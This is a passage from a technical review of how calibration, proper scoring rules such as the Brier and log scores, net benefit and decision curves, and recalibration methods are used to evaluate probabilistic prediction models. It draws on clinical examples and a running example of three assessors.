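If seven of ten cases forecast at 50% are positive, the squared gap is 0.04, the correction is 0.023 and 0.017 remains. If five are positive, the result is slightly below zero. For a correct forecast, the average over many samples is zero. Kumar and colleagues proved that the number of cases needed for a reliable estimate grows with the number of bins without the correction, but only with its square root with the correction. The correction does not address errors that cancel inside a bin, so Kumar and colleagues prefer models that can output only a limited set of probabilities. Each bin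 then holds a single value, which prevents this cancellation.

Using many bins makes a calibration estimate noisy, while using few lets overconfidence and underconfidence cancel within a bin. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes that any estimate has to account for both problems. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows that the bias of the binned squared calibration error fades only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of cases. It cites a proposal to make the number of bins proportional to the cube root of the sample size, so eight times as many cases would justify twice as many bins.

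*V-ECE* (2026) estimates the average gap without bins. The gap can be computed from the forecasts and outcomes once one knows whether each forecast is too high or too low. All of B's forecasts are too high, so averaging (forecast − outcome) over the 1,000 cases gives 0.23. With real models the direction varies, so the method trains a classifier on separate data to predict it. Where the classifier gets the direction wrong, the estimate is too low by an amount proportional to the local gap, so mistakes matter little where the model is nearly calibrated.

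### How far from calibrated?

Some failures of the ECE would remain with unlimited data. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2022), in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration*, give an example with two equally common kinds of case, one always negative and the other always positive. A forecaster who gives both kinds a 50% chance of being positive is perfectly calibrated and has an ECE of 0. A forecaster who gives the negative kind 49% and the positive kind 51% has an ECE of 0.49. The binned ECE for this second forecaster is also 0.49 with an even number of equal-width bins, because a boundary at 50% separates the two kinds, but it is 0 with an odd number, because both kinds fall into the middle bin. Błasiok and colleagues also cite two earlier studies of real models in which changing the number of bins changed which of two models looked better calibrated.

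They instead propose measuring how far the predictions would have to move to become calibrated. The distance from calibration is the smallest average of |f(x) − g(x)| that any perfectly calibrated predictor g can achieve, where f is the predictor under test. For the second forecaster it is at most 0.01, since moving both predictions to 50% would make them calibrated.

A doctor who takes that forecaster's figures at face value will treat the same people as with the calibrated 50%, unless the treatment threshold lies between 49% and 51%. The forecaster's distance from calibration is small because its figures do little harm when read this way, even though "51%" means certainty. The ECE is large because somebody who studied the outcomes could use the figures much better. For a system whose users will read the raw numbers, the distance is the more relevant measure.

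Forecasts and outcomes alone don't determine this distance exactly, because the nearest calibrated predictor might give different probabilities to two cases with the same forecast. Whether it can depends on details of the cases that the forecasts don't record. Błasiok and colleagues proved that two situations with identical forecasts and outcomes can have true distances of roughly 0.01 and 0.1, and that the larger distance is never much more than the square root of the smaller. *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) cites a related limit for an upper version of the distance, under which the number of cases needed to tell a large value from a small one grows at least with the square root of the number of possible inputs.

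Błasiok and colleagues identify three measures that reliably follow the true distance. Two of them, the smooth calibration error and the interval calibration error, follow it as closely as the square-root limit allows. The smooth calibration error is the largest possible average of w(v) × (y − v), where v is the forecast, y is the outcome and w is a weight between −1 and 1 that can't change by more than the forecast does. Without that limit on how fast w changes, the result would be the ECE. In the example, the weights at 49% and 51% can differ by at most 0.02, so the smooth calibration error is 0.005, while the ECE is 0.49.

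The second measure, the kernel calibration error, compares cases in pairs:

kernel error = √( (1/n²) Σ (yᵢ − vᵢ)(yⱼ − vⱼ) K(vᵢ, vⱼ) ).

The kernel K is larger the closer two forecasts are, so the result is large when cases with similar forecasts err in the same direction. The Laplace kernel, which falls off exponentially with the difference between forecasts, works, although the guarantee linking the result to the true distance from calibration is looser than for the other two measures. With the more familiar bell-shaped Gaussian kernel, a badly calibrated predictor can get a value close to zero.

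The third measure, the interval calibration error, modifies the ECE to account for bin width. Błasiok and colleagues proved that the distance from calibration is at most the binned ECE plus the width of the widest bin, and the measure is the smallest value of this sum over all binnings. The bound also helps in interpreting older papers, since an ECE of 0.02 with 15 equal-width bins guarantees only that the distance is at most 0.02 + 0.067, or about 0.09. Błasiok and colleagues recommend that analysts who still want to use the ordinary ECE add the bin width and shift all the bin boundaries by a random amount.

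A later measure, SmoothECE, smooths the errors instead of binning them. According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), the smoothing width is automatically set to equal the resulting error, so the analyst has no setting to adjust. The review also warns that two other measures have almost the same name, so "a smooth calibration error of 0.03" is ambiguous on its own.

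All of these measures give the constant forecaster a perfect score, since its distance from calibration is zero. For this reason, *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) criticises SmoothECE's diagrams for leaving out sharpness, which is roughly how informative the probabilities are. Without it, a reader can't easily tell which of two recalibration methods has lost more information.

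### More than two possible answers

For models that choose among many answers, the ECE that Guo and colleagues popularised uses only the model's top answer. Each case is that answer, which is right or wrong, and the probability is the model's confidence in it.

Kumar and colleagues illustrate the weakness with a diagnostic system that gives a patient a 50% chance of a benign tumour, a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer and a 40% chance of one of many other conditions. The top-answer ECE checks only the 50%. The 10% should decide whether she has more tests, but it could be wrong by a factor of five for every such patient without changing the ECE. Their marginal calibration error checks each class separately. It compares the probabilities that the system gives to, say, aggressive cancer with how often patients have it, then averages the squared gaps over the classes. The choice of measure can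 change which recalibration method looks best. Kumar and colleagues cite work in which temperature scaling, a popular method, was better calibrated than another method on the top answer but worse when each class was checked separately.

The strictest form of calibration requires the whole list of probabilities to match how often the outcomes occur. For example, among patients who receive probabilities of exactly 50%, 10% and 40% for three outcomes, the outcomes should occur in those proportions. Binning works poorly here because ten classes with ten intervals for each probability give 92,377 possible cells, nearly all of which would be empty in most test sets. Estimators without bins exist, but *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) concludes that there is no clear way to choose among them with limited data.

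### The case for a plot

In *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*, the published version of their guidance, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2025) assessed 32 performance measures, six of them for calibration. They recommend that every study of a medical prediction model report the AUC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit, and a plot showing predicted risks separately for people with and without the disease. They consider the six calibration numbers acceptable to report but inessential, because the numbers conceal the kind and direction of the error.

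Their simulation altered the true probabilities in several ways that kept the ranking, so the AUC was always 0.746, while the average ECE ranged from 0.03 to 0.47. Two of the altered versions had nearly the same ECE, 0.145 and 0.148, but one had an O:E ratio of 0.68 and would lead doctors to treat too many people, while the other had a ratio of 1.94 and would lead them to treat too few. ECE hides this difference, but a plot would make it easy to see.

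Their argument is convincing for a study of one model that doctors may use. It is weaker for a benchmark of fifty models, where few readers will study fifty plots and a ranking needs a number. A plot can also look good when individual predictions are wrong. In another version, Van Calster and colleagues set nearly everyone's prediction 4 points above or below their true risk, at random. The errors averaged out within each group, and the ECE rose only from 0.033 to 0.036. A plot of the whole population would not show these errors for the same reason, although separate plots for subgroups can reveal errors that follow a known characteristic such as age.

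Statistical tests are a poor substitute for a calibration plot. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test, long the standard in medicine, divides patients into arbitrary groups and returns a p-value that gives neither the size nor the direction of the error. It often misses serious miscalibration in small studies and flags trivial miscalibration in very large ones. In *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms*, Ebrahim (2026) compared about 30 such tests and found several that were much better, but concluded that analysts also need to look at the plot.

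The main obstacle to a good calibration plot is having too few cases. *Calibration* suggests at least 200 people with the disease and 200 without it for a precise curve, and accepts reporting only the intercept and slope in smaller studies. The ovarian study had enough, with 434 malignant and 460 benign tumours. The kidney disease study in which all five models had an AUC of 1.00 had too few, with 38 sick people and 23 healthy ones in the test set.

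## Scores that combine ranking, calibration and the cost of errors

Ranking and calibration can favour different models. *Decision curve analysis* describes two models that predict prostate cancer in men with a high level of PSA, a blood marker. The Sunnybrook model had a higher AUC than the PCPT model, 0.67 against 0.61, but it was somewhat miscalibrated. A urologist can't choose between them from these facts alone. Reporting an ECE next to each AUC doesn't settle the choice either, because, as *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) points out, there is no principled way to add the two numbers. Proper scoring rules avoid this problem by grading the predicted probabilities directly, and net benefit avoids it by counting the results of acting on them.

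### Scores that reward an honest probability

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a positive case and 0 for a negative one. A forecast of 70% costs 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, so lower is better. (Brier's original version adds the squared errors for both outcomes, so some papers report figures twice as large.)

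Suppose an event has a true chance of q and a forecaster says p. The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The forecaster can't change q(1 − q), and the other term is zero only if p = q. A score is strictly proper if, as here, only the honest probability gets the best expected result. The absolute difference between forecast and outcome is not strictly proper. If the true chance is 30%, a forecaster who says 30% loses 0.42 on average and one who says 0% loses only 0.30, so this score rewards rounding every forecast to 0% or 100%. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, found the same fault in an intuitive rule for forecasts of quantities such as temperature, in which the score is the probability density the forecaster gave the value that occurred. The percentage of correct calls at a 50% cutoff is proper but not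 strictly so, because forecasts of 51% and 99% get the same score.

The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It is also strictly proper, but it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2026) considers an event with a true chance of 10%. A forecast of 0% has an expected Brier score of 0.100, which is better than the 0.1125 for a forecast of 25%. Under the log score, the 25% forecast averages about 0.40, while the 0% forecast scores infinity the first time the event happens. The log score is the better choice where false certainty is dangerous, but one such mistake can outweigh thousands of good forecasts.

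### Splitting the Brier score

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split the Brier score into three parts, using groups of cases that share a stated probability. For group k, pₖ is that probability, oₖ is the observed share of positives and wₖ is the group's share of all cases. The base rate is o.

1. Within a group, the formula above applies with oₖ in place of q, so the average squared error is oₖ(1 − oₖ) + (pₖ − oₖ)².
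2. Averaging over the groups gives Σ wₖoₖ(1 − oₖ) + Σ wₖ(pₖ − oₖ)².
3. The first sum equals o − Σ wₖoₖ². An average of squares is the square of the average plus the variance, so Σ wₖoₖ² = o² + Σ wₖ(oₖ − o)².

Putting these together,

Brier score = o(1 − o) − Σ wₖ(oₖ − o)² + Σ wₖ(pₖ − oₖ)².

The first term, the uncertainty, depends only on the base rate. The second, the resolution, grows as the groups' outcome rates get further from the base rate, and it lowers the score. The third, the calibration error, is the square of the root-mean-square error in the previous section.

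With a base rate of 10%, the uncertainty is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.090. Assessors A and B sort the 1,000 cases into the same bands, so both have a resolution of 0.7 × 0.08² + 0.2 × 0.08² + 0.1 × 0.40² = 0.022. A's calibration error is 0, and B's is 0.7 × 0.18² + 0.2 × 0.32² + 0.1 × 0.40² = 0.059. The table also includes a forecaster who gives every case 10% and assessor C, who sorts the cases into two bands and is assumed to state their true rates, 2.4% and 45%.

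| | A | B | C | 10% for every case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.847 | 0.847 | 0.847 | 0.5 |
| Uncertainty | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Resolution | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.027 | 0 |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.059 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.068 | 0.127 | 0.063 | 0.090 |
| Log score | 0.232 | 0.435 | 0.215 | 0.325 |

B has a worse Brier score than the forecaster who can't tell cases apart, because B's calibration error is larger than its resolution. C scores better than A, although both are perfectly calibrated and have the same AUC. C's upper band contains 80 of the 100 positives and has an outcome rate far from the base rate. AUC and resolution both measure how well a forecaster sorts cases, but they do so differently.

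Splitting the Brier score into calibration error, resolution and uncertainty requires groups with many cases. If every case has a different stated probability, each group holds one case, and its outcome rate is 0% or 100%. The resolution then equals the uncertainty, and the whole Brier score counts as calibration error. Flores and colleagues avoid this by merging neighbouring cases with the algorithm that CORP uses for reliability diagrams.

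### From the cost of errors to a threshold

Let P be the profit from treating a person who has a disease and L the loss from treating a person who doesn't. As *Decision curve analysis revisited* explains, it pays to treat someone whose chance of disease is p if pP is greater than (1 − p)L. This happens when p is above the threshold

t = L / (L + P).

The odds at the threshold, t/(1 − t), are therefore L/P. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but causes an equally harmful side effect in 1% of people. A tenth of 10% is 1%, so the drug is worth taking for people whose risk of a heart attack is above 10%. If it cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%.

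Net benefit uses these odds to convert false positives into true positives:

net benefit = true positives / cases − (false positives / cases) × t/(1 − t).

At a threshold of 15%, a false alarm counts as 15/85, or 0.176, of a true positive. A flags 300 of the 1,000 cases, 86 of them positive and 214 negative. The false alarms offset 38 of the true positives, leaving 48 per 1,000 cases, a net benefit of 0.048. A test that found 48 of the positive cases and raised no false alarms would have the same net benefit. B flags all 1,000 cases, and its 900 false alarms offset 159 true positives. It has only 100, so its net benefit is −0.059. Flagging nobody has a net benefit of 0, so a clinic would do better flagging nobody than following B.

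| Threshold | A | B | C | Flag everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.075 | 0.053 | 0.075 | 0.053 |
| 15% | 0.048 | −0.059 | 0.063 | −0.059 |
| 25% | 0.033 | 0.015 | 0.048 | −0.200 |
| 30% | 0.029 | −0.006 | 0.039 | −0.286 |

A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds, along with lines for treating everyone and treating nobody. Vickers and colleagues recommend a model if it has the highest net benefit at every threshold that a reasonable doctor or patient might choose. Their prostate biopsy example stops at 20% because they consider it unreasonable to require a higher risk of aggressive cancer before a biopsy. B's curve beats both default strategies only for thresholds between 20% and about 29%. This is luck, because those thresholds fall between the 20% that B assigns to the low band and the 50% it assigns to the middle band.

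Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, suggest adding a curve that shows the best net benefit any cutoff on the model's scores could achieve. For B at 15%, the best cutoff flags the top two bands and gives a net benefit of 0.048, the same as A's. B's actual net benefit is −0.059, so it loses 0.107 through miscalibration, which is equivalent to losing more true positives than there are positive cases in the population.

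The ovarian tumour model ADNEX was useful despite being miscalibrated. At the 10% threshold it flagged 414 of the 434 malignant tumours and 164 of the 460 benign ones. Van Calster and colleagues calculated a net benefit of 0.44, compared with 0.43 for giving everyone advanced surgery. Because one true positive is worth nine false alarms at this threshold, the difference is equivalent to sparing about 13 in every 100 women an unnecessary advanced operation without missing any more cancers. ADNEX had a higher net benefit than advanced surgery for everyone or for no one at every threshold from 5% to 40%. Its probabilities were too low, though, so a cutoff at a predicted risk of 6% would have suited the 10% threshold better than a cutoff at 10%.

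Running a model also takes time and may involve unpleasant tests. Vickers and colleagues describe a way to include this burden in the net benefit. The analyst asks how many patients a doctor would be willing to test to find one case if the test were perfect, then subtracts one divided by that number from the net benefit. If the answer is 50, A's net benefit at 15% falls from 0.048 to 0.028.

Net benefit does not measure the accuracy of probabilities away from the threshold. An assessor who assigned probabilities of 1%, 16% and 99% to A's three bands would have the same net benefit as A at a 15% threshold, although only half of the people told 99% would turn out positive. For this reason, Van Calster and colleagues call net benefit semi-proper.

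### What the Brier score averages

The Brier score and net benefit are closely related. Let a false alarm cost t and a missed positive cost 1 − t, as in Hand's analysis of the AUC, and suppose users flag every case with a stated probability of at least t. They flag a negative case with stated probability p at every threshold up to p. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, this costs ∫₀ᵖ t dt = p²/2. They miss a positive case at every threshold above p, which costs (1 − p)²/2. These are half the Brier penalties, so the Brier score is twice the average loss when every threshold is equally likely. (Flores and colleagues print the result without the factor of 2, which doesn't change how models rank.)

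Gneiting and Raftery describe Schervish's general version of this result, in which each proper scoring rule corresponds to its own set of weights on the possible cost ratios. The log score gives more weight to thresholds near 0% and 100%, so it heavily penalizes confident wrong predictions.

At a single threshold the loss also determines the net benefit:

net benefit = base rate − loss / (1 − t).

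Millard and colleagues prove from this that the same model scores best on both measures at any one threshold. The measures can disagree only when they are averaged over several thresholds, and the Brier score averages over all of them. Only 35% of its weight falls on thresholds between 5% and 40%, the range that clinicians considered reasonable for ovarian surgery.

### Equal scores, different models

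Equal Brier scores can come from different combinations of resolution and calibration error. Suppose C predicted 62% for its upper band instead of the true rate of 45%. Its Brier score would rise from 0.063 to 0.068, the same as A's. At a threshold of 15%, C would still have the higher net benefit, 0.063 against 0.048. At 50%, C would flag 80 positives and 96 negatives, giving it a net benefit of −0.016, below A's 0.

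Brier scores from different populations aren't comparable, because the score's uncertainty term depends on the base rate. A model that predicts the base rate for every case scores 0.25 where half of the cases are positive, 0.09 where 10% are and about 0.01 where 1% are. A worthless model can therefore get an impressively low Brier score in a study of a rare disease.

Equal base rates don't fix this. Hoessly compares three populations in which half of the people have the disease. If everyone's true risk is 50%, a perfect forecaster scores 0.25 on average. If the risks are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, a perfect forecaster scores about 0.17, and if everyone's risk is either 0% or 100%, a perfect forecaster scores 0. In the evenly spread population, a forecaster who was off by up to 10 percentage points for each person would still score about 0.17, far better than the perfect forecaster in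 the first population.

The usual adjustment is a skill score, which gives 1 to a forecaster who is always certain and right and 0 to one who always states the base rate. For the Brier score it is

1 − Brier score / uncertainty,

which is 0.24 for A, 0.30 for C and −0.42 for B. The skill score removes the effect of the base rate but not the effect of how predictable people are. A perfect model still has a skill close to 0 if everyone's true risk is near the average. Gneiting and Raftery add that skill scores are generally improper, so a forecaster can gain by shading the honest probability, although for the Brier skill score the gain fades as the number of forecasts grows. Comparing models on exactly the same cases avoids all of these problems.

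### When the better Brier score belongs to the less useful model

Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, argued that the Brier score can mislead even on the same patients. Their example was a population of cancer patients in which the cancer has spread to nearby lymph nodes in 20%. Removing the nodes is fairly harmless, and missing the spread leads to a recurrence, so the threshold for surgery should be low. They compared four models, two yes-or-no tests and operating on everyone. The models all had an AUC of 0.75 and differed only in a constant added to the log odds.

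| | Brier score | Net benefit at 5% | At 10% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-calibrated model | 0.1386 | 0.1595 | 0.1236 | 0.0716 |
| Model that overstates risk | 0.1708 | 0.1583 | 0.1160 | 0.0423 |
| Model that understates risk | 0.1540 | 0.1483 | 0.0986 | 0.0413 |
| Model that severely understates risk | 0.1760 | 0.0921 | 0.0372 | 0.0076 |
| Test with sensitivity 95%, specificity 50% | 0.4100 | 0.1689 | 0.1456 | 0.0900 |
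| Test with sensitivity 50%, specificity 95% | 0.1400 | 0.0979 | 0.0956 | 0.0900 |
| Operate on everyone | 0.8000 | 0.1579 | 0.1111 | 0.0000 |

The model that understates risk has a better Brier score than the one that overstates it, but a lower net benefit at all three thresholds. At 5% and 10%, its net benefit is also lower than that of operating on everyone. The Brier score also ranks the specific test far above the sensitive one, which has the highest net benefit in the table at 5% and 10%. The gap between the two tests' Brier scores is partly artificial, because the calculation treats a positive result as a predicted risk of 100% and a negative one as 0%. When Assel and colleagues used each result's true predictive value instead, the specific test still had the better score, 0.1169 against 0.1386. They saw the same pattern in a published study of Zika virus, where a rule with 29% sensitivity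 and 97% specificity had a much better Brier score than one with 81% sensitivity and 58% specificity.

The example shows that nobody should choose a clinical test by its Brier score alone, but it doesn't show that the score is faulty as an average. Because the score is twice the average loss over all thresholds, the model that understates risk must do better at some thresholds above 20%, and by enough to outweigh its worse results below 20%. Those higher thresholds don't matter to this surgeon, but they could matter for a dangerous operation. The well-calibrated model also beats the other three on every measure in the table, so among models with the same ranking the conflict arises only when all of them are miscalibrated. Assel and colleagues say they use Brier scores in the early stages of building a model, but they object to using them to decide whether doctors should adopt it.

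### Averaging over plausible costs and base rates

Flores and colleagues accept the criticism and average only over plausible thresholds, say from a to b. At any threshold in that range, a stated probability below a leads to the same decision as a, and one above b leads to the same decision as b. The analyst can therefore move every probability outside the range to the nearer end and do the same with the outcomes, which are coded 0 or 1. The analyst then calculates a Brier score for each against the original outcomes, subtracts the outcomes' score from the forecasts' and divides by b − a. The result is twice the average loss within the range. For thresholds from 5% to 20%, the average loss per 1,000 cases is 30 for C, 39 for A, 79 for the forecaster who always says 10% and 113 for B. When Flores and colleagues repeated the comparison by Assel and colleagues with this score, its ranking closely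 matched the ranking by net benefit at a 5% threshold.

They also tested it on models of breast cancer risk. Recommendations for starting the preventive drug tamoxifen use risk thresholds from 1.66% to 3%. They compared four models with AUCs between 0.574 and 0.606. The one they had trained with a 2% threshold in mind had the worst ordinary Brier score, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others. But its score within the 1.66% to 3% range was the best, about 18% lower than the others'. The test used one data set and a model tuned to the range it was judged on, so it shows that the ranking can flip but not how often.

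Researchers rarely use measures of this kind. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, one each on machine learning, fairness and health. Accuracy was the most common measure at the machine learning and fairness conferences, and the AUC was the most common at the health conference. Fewer than 15% of papers used a proper scoring rule.

In *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, Flores and colleagues apply the same idea to base rates. They fix the cost ratio and ask an expert for the lowest and highest plausible base rates. They then adjust the model's probabilities to each base rate in that range with Bayes' rule and average a version of net benefit over the range. The weights are even on the log odds of the base rate, so a range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 has about half of its weight on either side of 1 in 1,000. The average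 is a log score with the probabilities limited to a range, so it is quick to calculate.

A decision curve shows net benefit only at the base rate in the test data. If model A moved to a clinic where 2% of cases were positive, and the clinic adjusted the model's probabilities correctly, its net benefit at a 15% threshold would fall from 0.048 to 0.0004. Where 30% were positive, it would be 0.229, compared with 0.176 for flagging everyone.

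The method relies on two strong assumptions. One is that somebody knows the new base rate and adjusts the probabilities. If nobody did so at the 2% clinic, A's net benefit would be −0.024, and the average would not reflect this. The other, which Webb and Ting questioned for ROC curves, is that positive cases look the same everywhere and so do negative ones. This second assumption suits diagnosis better than forecasts of future events such as heart attacks. The paper's own example, predicting whether intensive care patients will die in hospital, fits it poorly but does show the advantage of a common scale. The model separated patients who died from those who survived more sharply among African American patients than among white patients, but its predictions for African American patients were badly miscalibrated. The method expressed both effects in the same units. Flores and colleagues warn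 that the sample was too small to generalize from.

Averaging over thresholds also requires weights, and choosing them is a judgement about how harmful each kind of error is. Millard and colleagues point out that averaging net benefit assumes that catching a case is worth the same at every threshold. Averaging the Brier loss assumes that as a false alarm becomes more harmful, a miss becomes less harmful by the same amount. Older men have fewer years to gain from early detection of prostate cancer and a higher risk of complications from a biopsy, so both harms do change in the directions that the Brier loss assumes, though not necessarily by equal amounts.

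If one model is best at every plausible threshold, decision curves show this without any need to weight the thresholds. Curves are therefore the better tool for a hospital choosing between a few models, and the hospital can draw them separately for each base rate it expects. An average is more useful when curves cross or when a benchmark has to rank dozens of models, provided that it is reported with the range of thresholds and base rates it covers. An average over clinics with base rates of 2%, 10% and 30% would make model A look useful, while separate curves would show that it is almost worthless at the clinic with the 2% base rate.

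## Base-rate errors and what recalibration can repair

Assessor A's probabilities are correct in a population where 10% of cases are positive. In a clinic where 1% are positive, they would all be too high, although A would rank patients just as well as before. Simple arithmetic corrects this kind of error exactly. Other errors need recalibration, which fits a correction to observed outcomes and works only if future cases resemble the observed ones.

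### When only the base rate changes

Let π be the base rate. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a case with score s is positive:

odds = [P(s | positive) / P(s | negative)] × [π / (1 − π)].

The first bracket compares how often positive and negative cases get the score s. Suppose the disease becomes rarer but looks the same, so sick people get the scores that sick people got before, and healthy people the scores that healthy people got. The first bracket then keeps its value, and when the base rate moves to π′ only the second bracket changes:

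new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)].

A base rate of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, and 1% means odds of 1 to 99, so the odds of every case fall by a factor of 11. A's high band had a probability of 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, which become 1 to 11, or 8.3%. Counting 10,000 people at the new clinic gives the same answers.

| Band | Probability at a 10% base rate | Positives at the new clinic | Negatives at the new clinic | Probability at a 1% base rate |
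|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2% | 14 | 7,546 | 0.19% |
| Middle | 18% | 36 | 1,804 | 2.0% |
| High | 50% | 50 | 550 | 8.3% |

The AUC is still 0.847. Without correction, A's probabilities add up to about 782 expected cases, but only 100 people have the disease. A surgeon who operates when the predicted risk is at least 10% would operate on all 2,440 people in the top two bands, and 86 of them would have cancer. After correction, nobody's predicted risk reaches 10%.

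*Shift Happens* (2021) gives the version for any number of classes, which multiplies each class's probability by the ratio of its new share to its old share, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The method, often called prior correction, needs no outcomes from individual patients, but it does require knowing the new base rate. A clinic that guessed 2% when the true rate was 1% would give the high band a probability of 15.5% instead of 8.3%.

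Flores and colleagues show that prior correction also leaves any existing error in the log odds unchanged. In the high band, B overstates the odds ninefold, predicting 90% when the true rate is 50%. At the new clinic, B's corrected prediction would be 45% when the true rate is 8.3%, which is still nine times the right odds. In the low band, the gap between B's prediction and the true rate shrinks from 18 percentage points to 2, but B still overstates the odds about twelvefold.

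The formula assumes that the features of positives, and those of negatives, have the same distribution in every setting. Webb and Ting doubted this for cases where the features cause the outcome. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) applies this causal distinction to medicine. In diagnosis, the disease causes the symptoms, so a change in the mix of patients tends to worsen calibration and leave discrimination unchanged. In prognosis, the features lead to the outcome, so such a change tends to alter discrimination but not calibration.

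Suppose A predicts heart attacks, and a family doctor's 10,000 patients include 9,500 in the low band, 400 in the middle and 100 in the high band. If each band keeps its risk, 312 patients will have a heart attack, a base rate of 3.1%. A's original predictions of 2%, 18% and 50% are still right, but the AUC falls to 0.68 because the low band now contains most of the patients who will have a heart attack as well as most of those who won't. Someone who noticed the lower base rate and applied the formula would tell the patients at 50% risk that their risk was 22%.

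### Training data with an altered base rate

Developers often create base-rate errors themselves. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) notes that these errors come more often from training data that over-represents the rare class than from a change in prevalence. The rare class becomes over-represented when researchers recruit set numbers of patients and healthy controls, or when they rebalance the data so that a learning algorithm gives more weight to that class.

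Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, measured how rebalancing affected models on ten clinical data sets covering 605,842 patients. They trained each model on the original data and on three versions with equal numbers of positives and negatives, one for each rebalancing method. Random oversampling duplicates cases from the rarer class, random undersampling discards cases from the more common class, and SMOTE creates new cases between existing ones in the rarer class. On test data with the original base rate, AUC typically fell by 0.002 to 0.01, while the Brier score rose by 0.029 to 0.080.

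The prior correction formula predicts most of this miscalibration. If half of a model's training examples were positive, its log odds should need to shift by ln(π / (1 − π)), where π is the real base rate. The calibration intercept measures this shift. The table compares the predicted shifts with the intercepts that Andersen and colleagues measured.

| Task and model | Base rate | Predicted intercept | Original data | Oversampling | Undersampling | SMOTE |
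|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | 11.1% | −2.08 | 0.05 | −2.08 | −2.12 | −2.05 |
| Survival with sepsis, gradient boosting | 92.6% | 2.53 | −0.46 | 2.53 | 2.54 | 2.54 |
| High ketones in diabetes, logistic regression | 21.6% | −1.29 | −0.09 | −1.32 | −1.38 | −1.27 |
| Self-reported diabetes, neural network | 13.9% | −1.82 | −0.09 | −1.71 | −1.83 | −1.47 |
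| Death within 48 hours, gradient boosting | 4.6% | −3.03 | −0.05 | −0.91 | −3.16 | −0.36 |

In the first three rows, every rebalanced model is wrong by almost exactly the predicted amount, so a developer who knows the altered base rate can correct the error without new data. The last row fits the prediction less closely. A flexible model can nearly memorize duplicated or invented cases, and its errors on new patients then don't follow a simple shift. Andersen and colleagues also cite earlier simulations in which standard recalibration didn't fully remove the damage from rebalancing.

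In one of their results, rebalancing did improve discrimination. For predicting low blood sugar in intensive care, undersampling raised a random forest's AUC from 0.88 to 0.91, but its Brier score worsened from 0.016 to 0.118. Andersen and colleagues recommend training on the original data and moving the operating threshold if the model misses too many cases.

### Four ways to correct a probability

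Prior correction uses only two base rates. Three other common methods use outcomes from cases that the model didn't train on. In each method, the analyst fits a curve that maps the model's stated probabilities to the observed frequencies.

Platt scaling, which John Platt devised in 1999 for a type of classifier that doesn't output probabilities, fits two numbers:

corrected log odds = a + b × score.

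If the score is already a probability in log odds form, this is the same equation as the regression for the calibration slope.

Temperature scaling fits one number, T, and divides the log odds by it. A T of 2 turns 90% into 75% and 99% into 91%. With more than two possible answers, the method divides the model's raw score for each answer by T before converting the scores to probabilities, so the model's top answer stays the same. Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling worked well for overconfident image classifiers. With two classes, it cannot move a prediction of 50%, so it is unsuitable for correcting a base-rate error.

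Isotonic regression merges neighbouring cases as CORP does for reliability diagrams, and gives each merged group its observed rate of positives.

If A had been trained on balanced data, its figures would be 16%, 66% and 90%, which are close to B's 20%, 50% and 90%. An analyst might therefore guess that B was trained on balanced data and apply a prior correction from 50% to 10%. The table compares this correction with the three methods fitted to the 1,000 cases, of which 100 are positive.

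| | Low band | Middle band | High band |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 2% | 18% | 50% |
| B's stated probability | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Prior correction | 3% | 10% | 50% |
| Temperature scaling | 12% | 50% | 96% |
| Platt scaling | 3% | 12% | 55% |
| Isotonic regression | 2% | 18% | 50% |

Temperature scaling makes the high band worse. The low band contains 700 of the 1,000 cases and needs more extreme probabilities, so the best single temperature is about 0.71, which raises the high band's prediction from 90% to 96%. Isotonic regression looks perfect here only because it was fitted to the same 1,000 cases used to evaluate it. With 100 cases, the low band would contain about 70, and there is a 24% chance that none would be positive. Isotonic regression would then assign the band a risk of 0%, and the next positive case there would receive an infinite log-score penalty. Platt scaling is less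 sensitive to such chance results, so it is usually safer when outcomes are few.

The first three methods leave the AUC unchanged if b and T are positive, but isotonic regression can change it slightly by creating ties.

Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, trained ten models to identify the 5.7% of 442,067 respondents to a US health survey who had had a heart attack. All ten models initially had an AUC of about 0.89. The researchers then removed two features that are mostly consequences of heart disease (an earlier diagnosis of angina or coronary disease, and a chest scan), and every model's AUC fell by about 0.05, to between 0.840 and 0.844.

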